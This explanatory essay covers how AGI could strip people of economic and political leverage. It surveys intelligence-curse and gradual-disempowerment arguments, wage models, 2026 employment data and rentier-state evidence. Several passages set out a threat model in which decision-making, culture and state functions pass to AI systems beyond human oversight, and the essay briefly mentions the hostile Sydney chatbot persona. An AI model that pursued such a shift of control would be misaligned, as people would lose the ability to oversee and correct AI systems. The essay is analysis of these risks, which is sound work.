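# Loss of human economic leverage under AGI: gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

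## Why replacing all labour would differ from earlier automation

Economic leverage is people's power to win concessions from governments and companies that need their work, taxes or spending. Most people's leverage comes almost entirely from being able to do a job. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people, could take that leverage away. If AI and robots did every paid task more cheaply than people, employers would no longer need workers and governments would no longer need workers' taxes. People might still have an income, from savings or from the state, but those in power would have much less reason to listen to them.

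The argument took its current form over a few months. In the essay "Capital, AGI, and human ambition", published on 28 December 2024, Rudolf Laine argued that AI able to replace labour would make capital matter more and people less. In January 2025 Luke Drago named the idea in *The Intelligence Curse* and compared AGI to oil, which lets some states prosper without a productive population. The same month, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) described a wider process in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state although no AI ever seizes power. In April Drago and Laine combined and extended their essays into a series, also called *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). In July Kulveit and colleagues presented a version of their paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential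 Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Drago and Laine worry mainly about what states and companies will do once they stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues add that much of the power might pass to the AI systems themselves.

### How work gives people leverage

Work gives people a hold over institutions in at least five ways:

- Workers whom a firm cannot easily replace can demand high wages, and more than wages. Drago and Laine's example is the Silicon Valley company that does its engineers' laundry. Nobody thinks the laundry brings in revenue, but it may keep an engineer from leaving.
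- Workers can strike, which hurts an employer only if nobody else can do the job.
- Workers pay taxes. A state that lives on those taxes gets richer when its people become more productive, so it has a selfish reason to build schools and keep honest courts.
- Armies need soldiers, and a government that wants to use force has to get a large number of people to go along with it. Drago and Laine expect AI armies to remove that check.
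- Workers spend what they earn, which steers what companies make, and they can boycott a company they dislike.

Votes are a separate source of power and would not disappear with jobs, at least not directly.

Kulveit and colleagues put the US labour share (the fraction of national income paid to people for their work) at about 60%, and consumer spending at about 70% of GDP. People therefore do most of the producing and most of the buying. The two figures are linked, since most consumers have money to spend only because they are paid for their work.

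### The lump of labour fallacy

For two centuries, people have predicted that machines would cause mass unemployment, and they have been wrong. Economists often trace the mistake to the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. Machines made production cheaper, demand grew, and people moved into jobs that had not existed before.

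The argument about AGI holds even if new tasks keep appearing without end, because it assumes that AI will do those too. Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) defines AGI as able to substitute for people in all tasks, including "any new tasks that could be created in the future". Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain why that might be so. A new job is mostly a new combination of old mental operations. Prompt engineering, which sounded novel when it appeared, consists of defining a goal, writing a draft, reading the result, judging it and deciding whether to try again. A machine that can do each of those operations can do the job as soon as it appears.

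Earlier machines left some tasks to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. In a talk published as *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek says that no economic law makes technology create jobs, and that it regularly did so during a period when people were the scarce input.

Full labour substitution means that AI and robots can do every paid task more cheaply than people. An economy where they can do 95% of those tasks more cheaply may behave quite differently from one where they can do all of them.

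### The wage ceiling and comparative advantage

An employer who can choose between a person and a computer will not pay the person more than the computer costs for the same work. That cost includes what the computer could earn doing other work. If a drug company would pay $10 for an hour on a set of chips, then using that hour to draft contracts costs $10, even if the electricity costs much less.

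Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives the ceiling as a formula. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, the wage for a skill *s* is at most

W(*s*) = A × CEU(*s*)

where CEU(*s*), the "compute-equivalent units" of the skill, is the amount of computing needed to replicate the most computationally demanding task that people with this skill do, and A is the extra output that one more unit of computing yields. Some people may do jobs that no one has bothered to automate. They earn less than the ceiling, because at a higher wage somebody would bother.

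Suppose, using invented numbers, that the computing needed to do a bookkeeper's work costs $40 an hour, then $10, then $2, and a person needs $5 an hour to live. Employers won't pay the bookkeeper more than the computing costs. At $40 this limit hardly matters. At $10 the bookkeeper takes a large pay cut but gets by. At $2 employers will still offer work, but the bookkeeper cannot live on the pay.

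This also answers economists' most common objection, comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on the work for which it gives up least. Chips are limited, so leaving some work to people should always be profitable. That is correct, and it holds in the example. An employer who hires the bookkeeper for $1.90 frees computing that earns $2 elsewhere. The employer gains 10 cents and the bookkeeper gets $1.90 instead of nothing, but the bookkeeper still can't buy enough food. As Barnett argues, comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but puts no lower limit on the wage. In an economy of people only, the lower limit is what workers need to survive, because if they are paid less, some die, labour becomes scarce and wages recover. With AGI, the limit is the cost of running the AI, which could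 be far lower.

According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the ceiling on wages would fall from $40 to $2 in about 14 months. The actual fall would probably be slower, because benchmarks are easier than jobs and because chip time becomes more valuable as chips become more useful, which pushes the ceiling back up.

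### What the economic models predict

Korinek and Suh rank all tasks by how much computing they require. Machines can do any task below a threshold that rises over time, while only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks complement one another, like the stages of a production line, so early automation raises wages because machines speed up everything else and the human tasks become the valuable bottleneck. As automation continues, displaced workers crowd into the few remaining tasks until labour is no longer scarce and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. This can happen well before machines can do the last task. Investment in more machines makes the remaining human tasks scarcer again, so wages depend on how fast investment proceeds relative to automation.

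In their simulations, wages depend on how quickly automation proceeds and how hard the remaining tasks are to automate. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse and start to recover around the ninth year. If machines take over only a small, constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages can rise forever. Their parameters imply that in the collapse, wages fall from about 1.4 to 0.5 in the model's units, nearly two-thirds below the starting level.

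Restrepo's result is milder for wages but harsher for the labour share. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth stalls (energy, logistics, science), from supplementary work, which an expanding economy could do without (he suggests the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics). As computing grows without limit, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, and output then grows with the amount of computing. The labour share is at most the computing needed to replicate all human work, divided by the sum of that amount and all the computing in the economy. Since the amount needed to replicate human work stays fixed while total computing keeps growing, the share goes to zero.

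Yet in this model total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level. The proof is a thought experiment in which a small group of workers moves to a zone without AGI and produces as people did before. They would earn the old wages. If the wider economy is efficient, moving them cannot raise total output, so they must already be producing, and earning, at least as much outside the zone.

This guarantee still allows a large fall from today's wages, because Restrepo's "pre-AGI" economy uses no computing and his model contains no other machines. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which capital already does about 61% of tasks and has raised wages far above the machine-free level. When wages collapse in their model, they return to exactly the level that the equations give for an economy with no automation, which is consistent with Restrepo's result.

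The guarantee also fails if land, energy or some other finite resource is scarce, because people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks the damage would be limited because AGI would help expand the supply. He adds that wages and rents combined would still rise, though this would mainly help people who own land. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic. When they give a fixed resource a 10% share of output, wages peak after about ten years even in their most benign scenario.

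Barnett builds his forecast on the same mechanism. He expects innovation to hold wages up for a while, then to slow as technology nears physical limits, after which the shortage of land and energy pushes wages down. The decline can be slow. In his equations, if land accounts for a tenth of output and technology stands still, a thousandfold increase in both labour (people plus AI) and capital halves the wage. He puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. These are one person's guesses, and other informed people disagree. In the newsletter Empiricrafting, the economist Seth Benzell gave about 70% odds that real wages a century after AGI will be higher than today's, and his colleague Andrey Fradkin doubted that results about an infinite future are much use for predicting the next hundred years.

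Barnett says he is forecasting wages, not welfare. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and expect most people to be much better off as their wages collapse, because they will have income from investments and other sources. They were writing for Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation. Even if they are right about income, the argument that people would lose leverage still holds. The clearest case is the economy Restrepo models, where workers might earn as much as they ever did while contributing a vanishing share of output. He writes that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed". A general strike in that economy would therefore do little to reduce output.

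Two papers dispute Restrepo's premise that AI will do all the essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that, under a standard production function, a single essential physical task that machines cannot do can keep the labour share permanently above zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues similarly for the task of checking AI agents' work, because hidden damage accumulates when output goes unverified. Both results follow if the task stays human. The verification argument seems weaker, since checking is mental work that AI might learn. Even if checking stays human, a few expert checkers could have enormous leverage while everyone else has none.

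### Pyramid replacement and the evidence of 2026

Drago and Laine also predict that AI will replace white-collar workers from the bottom up, which they call pyramid replacement. Large white-collar firms have many juniors and few seniors. When AI can do entry-level work cheaply, they expect most firms to hire fewer juniors at first rather than fire anyone. As the systems improve, firms will stop hiring for the next layer too, then lay people off during a recession or after a bad quarter. Middle managers will go next, until only executives remain. In some firms AI will replace the executives as well, though Drago and Laine call this stage their most speculative. They list several things that could slow the process, including regulation, unions, sceptical managers and jobs that depend on prestige or personal contact.

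The best evidence on the first stage is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

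The mechanism fits the prediction well. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Job losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it as an aid. Base pay barely changed, so a study of wages alone would have missed the job losses.

Whether AI caused this decline is less certain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. They find an 18% decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. The decline shrinks to 9% when they account for how many people in each occupation have degrees, and to a statistically insignificant 8% when they also account for interest rates and remote work. The divergence is smaller in national surveys, and some of it began before ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed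 interest rates, while Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blamed a job market with little hiring or firing. Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *신입 채용 감소, AI 때문인가 경기 때문인가*, cites a New York Fed analysis that dates the drop in job postings for exposed occupations to before ChatGPT. Other evidence points to AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK. Lee also reports a Bank of Korea finding that 94% of the 285,000 youth jobs lost in South Korea between June 2022 and June 2026 were in highly exposed industries, which meanwhile added 173,000 jobs for people in their fifties. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

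There is almost no evidence so far for the later stages. Total employment in the ADP firms grew by about 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed occupations. If automation were moving up the pyramid, workers aged 26 to 30 should be affected next, and there are faint signs of this. Among firms tracked from 2018, this group shows a relative decline of 5%. Adjusting for education barely changes that figure, but it is not statistically significant with or without the adjustment. Among firms tracked from 2021, the decline is 7%, and the same adjustment cuts it to about 1%. The data fit about equally well with a rival account, in which AI replaces textbook knowledge but makes experience more valuable, so senior staff gain for as long as AI cannot acquire what they know.

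Broader figures are harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied. In industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average. The researchers named interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes other than AI.

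The labour share is falling too. According to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows the share 1.6% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier. The bureau's levels are not comparable with the 60% given by Kulveit and colleagues, whose source measures the share differently. But the bureau's figure was 63.9% in early 2000, and much of the decline since then came before generative AI. AI would become the obvious explanation only after several more years of unusually fast decline.

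### Who would buy the products?

No single company has a reason to stop short of replacing all its workers, even though it seems that companies would have no customers if nobody earned wages. A company that keeps its staff bears the whole cost, but gets back only the small part of their wages that they spend on its products.

Drago and Laine argue that the economy can keep running without mass consumers because production will serve whoever has resources and goals. States want territory and security, companies want to enrich their owners, and some of the very rich may want to colonise Mars. Companies that sell to the public would shrink, while those that sell land, energy, chips and robots to other companies and governments would grow. At the extreme, they write, much of the economy could run "in loops that avoid human consumers entirely".

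An economy can grow even as consumption falls as a share of output, because spending on new data centres and power stations is demand just as spending on groceries is. In Korinek and Suh's simulated AGI economy, which grows at 18% a year, the parameters imply that 56% of output eventually goes into investment. That leaves 44% for consumption, compared with about 70% in the United States today. Their model has a single household that owns all the capital, so everyone in it benefits from the growth. In a real economy, people with no wages and no capital would have only what owners or governments chose to give them.

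## Why governments might stop investing in their citizens

Drago and Laine argue that governments now have two reasons to give people anything. People bring a return on investment, usually through taxes, and they can affect a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. Companies have similar motives, which is why some provide laundry service for their engineers. The intelligence curse is Drago and Laine's claim that states, corporations and bureaucracies with large resources ("powerful actors") will lose their incentive to invest in people once their income comes from AI.

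### How the incentive disappears

The argument is that as AI takes over the work, income would move from workers to the owners of AI and of what it needs, such as chips and land, so tax revenue would come mainly from those owners. Schools and clinics, which used to pay for themselves through higher tax revenue, would lose money, and a government could cut them without hurting its budget. Citizens who objected would have little to bargain with, because the government would no longer depend on their work for revenue.

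Suppose, again using invented numbers, that some extra schooling costs the state $10,000 and adds $60,000 to a pupil's lifetime earnings. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets back $18,000, a profit of $8,000. If AI cuts those extra earnings by 90%, to $6,000, the state gets back $1,800 and loses $8,200. The state starts losing money once the extra earnings fall by more than about 44%.

If wages held up, as they do in Restrepo's model, the state would still get its $18,000, but it might get much more by spending the money on something else. If capital earned 18% a year, the growth rate of Korinek and Suh's simulated economy, $10,000 spent on data centres would grow to about $270,000 in 20 years.

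In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that the owners of capital have always depended on other people's skills and labour. Once they no longer do, elites will have a reason to undo the reforms of the twentieth century, including public education. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He also thinks that advanced economies built their welfare states to stave off socialist revolution. If so, governments acted at least partly out of fear, and not only for the tax returns on schooling.

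Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). When other countries' revenue starts to look like that of these three, they write, the intelligence curse is taking hold. Revenue sources would be a poor warning sign on their own, because Norway and the DRC get similar shares from resources, yet Norway has some of the highest living standards in the world and nearly three-quarters of people in the DRC lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

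### What oil states do for their people

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people's work. The resource curse is the disputed finding that resource-rich countries tend to have worse growth, institutions or living standards than comparable countries. Drago and Laine expect AGI to turn ordinary states into something like rentier states, with the same bad results.

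Political scientists disagree about what those results are. Formal models of oil-rich autocracies predict that rulers will neglect their citizens, because they gain little from an educated population and may fear it. Rentier state theory, which grew largely out of studies of the Middle East, predicts that rulers will provide generous free services to keep people quiet. Drago and Laine's forecast is closer to that of the formal models.

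Each prediction fits some countries. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, well below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Infant mortality normally counts only deaths in the first year of life, so these figures, if anything, understate the gap between the two countries.

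Oman found oil in the mid-1960s, but Sultan Said spent 75% of the 1968 budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He thought schools produced rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". A left-wing rebellion was growing in the south, partly because Omanis could see that neighbouring countries were getting richer, and by 1970 it threatened to spread to the rest of the country. That July, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. Within three years, Oman went from 3 schools to 68 and from 13 clinics to 29.

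Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers with oil money will mostly keep it unless an organised mass movement might overthrow them. Under that threat, oil lets them pay for both welfare and a bigger army, which a poorer government can't do. Rulers prefer this to sharing power because they keep control over policy.

Oman had unusually influential British advisers, so Eibl and Hertog also tested the idea on a global sample. They compared oil-rich countries where a movement was trying to take over the central government with a weighted mix of countries that faced no such threat. In the 15 years after the threat appeared, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened countries than in the comparison group. They found no such gain where rebels wanted to secede or where the country had little oil. The estimate rests on only nine countries, and the broader pattern holds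 only for left-wing movements, which are the most likely to demand redistribution.

Drago and Laine argue against relying on revolt as a protection against the intelligence curse. They say the underlying incentive to neglect people would remain, a regime that gave in could later return to repression, and AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make revolt hopeless.

Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last once they exist, partly because cutting them gives the opposition something to rally around. This casts some doubt on the fear that regimes would withdraw their concessions. But the risk of a backlash deters only a ruler who still fears the opposition, so Drago and Laine's case depends mostly on whether AI would make revolt hopeless.

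### Democracies that find oil

Democracy may be a better protection. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019), cited by Drago and Laine, compared each of 12 developing countries with a weighted average of similar countries that had not had an oil shock. Most of the 12 ended up less democratic than their comparison group, by 8% on average. Often they had failed to democratise when others did. Vietnam, for example, stayed at −7 on a democracy scale from −10 to 10, while its comparison group rose to about 6. India and Colombia, the only two that had been strongly democratic beforehand, showed no significant change.

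This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers only two countries, and neither depended heavily on oil. Resource income was about 2% of GDP in India and 7% in Colombia in the years before the shock. Masi and Ricciuti also dated the shock to the peak of oil discoveries, after which new finds decline, rather than to the first discovery. They suggest that rulers increased their control because less oil remained to be found. AI revenue would presumably keep growing, so rulers would not have that motive.

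Norway, which is not among the 12, is the leading success. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, a good legal system and an attentive press. According to Drago and Laine, its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who says it is hard to know how far other countries could copy Norway, especially those at a very different stage of political development. The rich democracies where AGI seems likely to have its first large effects are at a fairly similar stage, so Norway's example is more relevant to them than to most countries that find oil. But Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and its government has always needed its people's work.

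### Does oil really cause authoritarianism?

Some political scientists doubt that oil makes states autocratic. Many oil states might have been autocracies anyway, for reasons that long predate the oil. To account for this, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, collected data going back as far as 1800 and used models that remove the effect of fixed differences between countries. They found no resource curse, and concluded that at most eight of the 53 states that relied on resources might have suffered from one.

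Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They agreed that there was no strong curse before the 1970s but found a pronounced one from about 1980. Until the late 1960s, a few large international companies took most of the profits from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and began to receive the money themselves. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of larger producers. Andersen and Ross also criticised the conclusion about the 53 states because it lacks a comparison group. Most of those states became more democratic, but states without oil went further.

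The reply is persuasive. The theory is about governments that live on resource income, and few governments did so before the 1970s.

The effects of AI may therefore also depend on who gets the money. AI profits go to companies first, and most governments would receive a share only by taxing them. Those governments would have to keep the companies happy, much as they now have to keep workers reasonably happy. Carvalho expects leading AI firms to be able to threaten whole countries by cutting off access to their systems, which he compares to a national strike. He also expects the industry to be mainly in the United States and China. Other governments might lose much of their revenue from wages and get little AI revenue to replace it.

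The evidence that oil makes people poorer is weaker than the evidence that it makes countries less democratic. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, looked at major discoveries since 1950 in countries that had not previously been resource-rich. GDP per head and education levels rose, infant mortality fell, and democratic institutions got worse. Eibl and Hertog point out that studies that find oil states neglecting health and education often compare them with other countries that have the same GDP per head. This is misleading because oil can raise GDP very quickly, so a country that was poor until recently is judged against countries with much stronger economies.

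This counts against Drago and Laine's prediction of mass poverty. It fits better with the narrower claim that people can lose political influence while their living standards rise.

### Does paying taxes make people more demanding?

The usual explanation for oil's effect on democracy is that people who pay taxes expect something in return. Two field experiments have tested whether they do.

In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large Congolese city, began collecting property tax door to door in a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) found that 11.6% of owners paid in the selected neighbourhoods, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Residents of the selected neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points (31%) more likely to attend a town hall meeting or hand in an evaluation of the government, although doing so cost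 the average participant about a day's household income.

Many of them used the tax to bargain. One person complained that the government did nothing about erosion, "so why should we pay?" Those who had paid were no more likely to take part than those who had not. This also suggests bargaining, because people who haven't paid yet can still threaten not to, a threat that people who owe no tax can't make.

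Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, ran an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that relies on oil and gas revenue and central government transfers. Some paid a simulated tax and learned what share of the district's budget came from taxes, while the rest paid nothing and learned what share came from windfalls. The taxpayers were about 5 percentage points more willing to monitor the budget and about 6 points more likely to use a postcard to tell the incumbent they were dissatisfied. They were no more willing to take part in politics in general. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that a team re-ran the analysis and reproduced seven of the paper's eight main claims exactly or approximately.

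Paler also told some people in both groups how the district spent its money. Once they knew, those in the windfall group cared as much about misused funds as the taxpayers did. Taxation may therefore matter mainly because it makes people more attentive, and publishing clear accounts might have some of the same effect.

It is hard to say how much this tells us about AGI. The effects are modest, and both experiments introduced a new tax, whereas AGI would remove an old one from people who have had decades to get used to making demands. Novelty may explain part of the result in Kananga, where most residents had never faced a formal tax. The research centre ICTD says the effect might wear off as people get used to paying. More importantly, both experiments measured what citizens do, while Drago and Laine's argument is mainly about whether a government that doesn't need its citizens would listen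 to them.

### Voters, and how AI differs from oil

An elected government has to listen to voters to some extent. If it closes schools, it will lose votes, whether or not the schools pay for themselves. Rich democracies already spend large sums on pensioners, who vote but will never earn enough to repay the money in tax. In the schooling example, the state acts like a business, but elected governments often don't. Drago and Laine accept much of this. They include votes among the reasons powerful actors care about people, and they think democracy is probably necessary for breaking the intelligence curse.

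Without economic leverage, citizens would have to rely almost entirely on their votes to keep governments investing in them. A government that cancelled an election today might face strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refused its orders. If AI did the work, generated the government's revenue and made up the army, voters would have to rely on the courts and on officials' willingness to obey the law. Governments do support pensioners who no longer work, but this offers limited reassurance because those governments still depend on everyone else's work.

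Drago and Laine also expect competition between states to discourage spending on citizens. The money would come largely from taxes on AI companies, leaving them less to invest, so a state that spent generously could fall behind one that didn't. This concern seems overstated for an economy growing as fast as the one Korinek and Suh describe. At 18% growth a year, a programme that costs 10% of output today would cost less than 0.4% in 20 years if its real cost stayed the same. A government could maintain today's services very cheaply, though people might then have a tiny share of the economy's output.

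In other respects AI looks worse than oil. Oil states still need some engineers, officials and soldiers, while a state where AI could do all the work would need none. Oil also runs out, or at least people expect demand for it to fall, so oil states have some reason to develop other industries. Saudi Arabia is trying to do this through its Vision 2030 programme, and Drago and Laine think its attempt to reform its treatment of women at the same time is connected. A state that got its income from AI would have no such reason to prepare its people for work.

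Another difference is that an oil state can sell its oil abroad, so its income does not depend on what its own people can afford. AI companies sell to businesses whose customers mostly live on wages, so during the transition a government that let its citizens become poor would damage its own revenue. This protection would weaken as companies, governments and the very rich came to do most of the buying.

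The best reason to expect rich democracies to do better than most oil states is that they start with elections, courts and a free press, as Norway did. No democracy has yet had a government that needed almost nothing from its people, so nobody knows how long these institutions would last if one did.

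## How human influence over the economy, culture and the state could erode together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if citizens lost their economic leverage, their remaining protections of elections, courts and a free press would weaken too, because these depend on human work. If AI replaced officials, judges, soldiers and journalists as well as taxpayers, people could lose influence over the whole of society at about the same time.

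The argument has six steps. "Alignment" here means how far a system, whether an AI or an economy, gives people what they want.

1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so. This is an observation, and a modest one, since Kulveit and colleagues don't argue that these systems are just.
2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human action, such as voting, and their reliance on human work and thought. This is an explanation of the present, and harder to check than a plain observation.
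3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both of these will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want. This is a prediction.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do. This is a prediction too, although the harmful rewards already exist.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one will spread to the others. Anyone can observe the connections today, but the spread is a prediction.
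6. People will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. This is the most speculative prediction.

The damage from replacing workers depends heavily on how much of institutions' good behaviour comes from needing people. If it comes mainly from votes, laws and habit, the damage might be limited. The steps also suggest that institutions would serve people worse, but not how much worse. Institutions could serve people somewhat worse than they do now without coming close to the catastrophe in the last step.

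### Explicit and implicit alignment

Explicit alignment is deliberate steering, as when people vote, boycott companies, go on strike or give money to causes. Implicit alignment arises because institutions can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of buying a coffee. Farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay for it because they do useful work too. The coffee trade serves people reasonably well although nobody planned it that way.

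Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. People notice elections more readily than a government's need for willing taxpayers and competent clerks, but that need may have done much to keep governments responsive to citizens. They argue that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies after two generations.

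For the same reason, the claim is hard to test. Even oil states need some of their people, so they can't show what happens when a government needs none.

### Why companies would hand over decisions

Cheaper labour is only one of the pressures on companies to replace people with AI. A company that insists on human approval for every investment or choice of supplier will lose to one that lets a faster and better AI decide. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI for the cost of the computing. Companies that employ people must also deal with minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, but few comparable rules or costs apply to AI.

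Kulveit and colleagues add that expecting automation can help bring it about. If students and employers think AI will soon do a job, they have less reason to spend time or money on training for it. Skilled people then become scarce, and companies need the AI sooner.

Besides losing their wages, people could lose control over what the economy does, because competition would push them to delegate decisions to AI. AI systems would choose what to build and whom to buy from, at a speed and scale that nobody could supervise. But delegating decisions is different from giving up ownership. Davidson (2025) points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that an owner could let AI run a business with no oversight and still collect the profits. Competition therefore doesn't explain why AI would end up with the money.

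### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as things that compete to spread, a little like organisms. Until now, they have all needed human hosts. Those that were useful, such as recipes and money, spread partly because the communities that adopted them did well. Harmful ones could spread too, but a community that adopted a sufficiently destructive ideology would fail, and the ideology would usually disappear with it.

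AI could remove that limit. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates, an idea could spread because it is easy for machines to reproduce, even if it ruins the people who believe it. AI could also test variations of an idea much faster than people can, and find the most addictive or divisive ones before anyone learns to resist them.

The paper's early example of culture that doesn't need human hosts is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney is only a weak example, since it did little harm and spread partly because people found it fascinating.

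Davidson calls the point about the lost limit a great one, but he expects people to keep control of culture as long as they have most of the money. They would still choose what to consume, even if AI produced nearly everything. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

Kulveit replied in the comments that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture can therefore shape what consumers want. His example is anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power, which he says influence right-wing discussion in the United States and even Elon Musk's views. Davidson found this interesting but noted that people would own the AI systems that produce the culture. That ownership offers limited protection if the owners are companies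 competing for attention, as social media companies already do.

Another commenter gave a better reason for hope. The French court read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because no aristocratic writer was as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce, so even a group with 1% of the resources might produce material as engaging as everyone else's.

### Police, soldiers and laws

A government has to worry that its soldiers will refuse orders. It also can't mistreat its soldiers and police, or the people they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Automated forces would end that worry, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began.

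Governments would have legitimate reasons to automate. AI could process cases faster and more consistently than human officials, and a country that refused to use it might fall behind its rivals. AI officials would also be less likely to take bribes or build up power of their own. Kulveit and colleagues list as another attraction that AI officials would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. That would appeal to a ruler, but it would endanger everyone else by removing officials who might resist the ruler's orders.

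The law could change in a similar way. If AI drafted statutes, interpreted them and decided cases, statutes would no longer need to be simple enough for people to follow. Most people already need a lawyer for complicated legal matters. They might come to need one AI to find out what the law is and another to check the answer.

### How losses spread

Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections between the economy, culture and the state can also spread harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. An AI industry would have similar reasons to oppose regulation, and possibly far more money. If it succeeded, it would become richer and gain still more influence.

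Using one system to repair another can also make people more dependent on the first. If the state replaces lost wages, it gains leverage over the people it pays. If it protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would help with both problems, but it would also leave the state more exposed to any preferences voters had picked up from AI-made culture.

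The paper's tobacco example leaves out the later decline in smoking. After researchers established that smoking kills, governments taxed it and restricted advertising, and smoking fell sharply in many rich countries. The industry's influence delayed this correction by decades but did not prevent it. Researchers, courts and voters made the correction, and whether AI would be different depends on whether they would still have any power.

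### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means people stay well off but lose influence. A family might have a comfortable home, excellent medical care and a rising income from investments or the state. Crime is low and elections happen on schedule. But politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, and most economic activity goes into building computing infrastructure for purposes no person chose. Kulveit and colleagues see a parallel in the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries around them.

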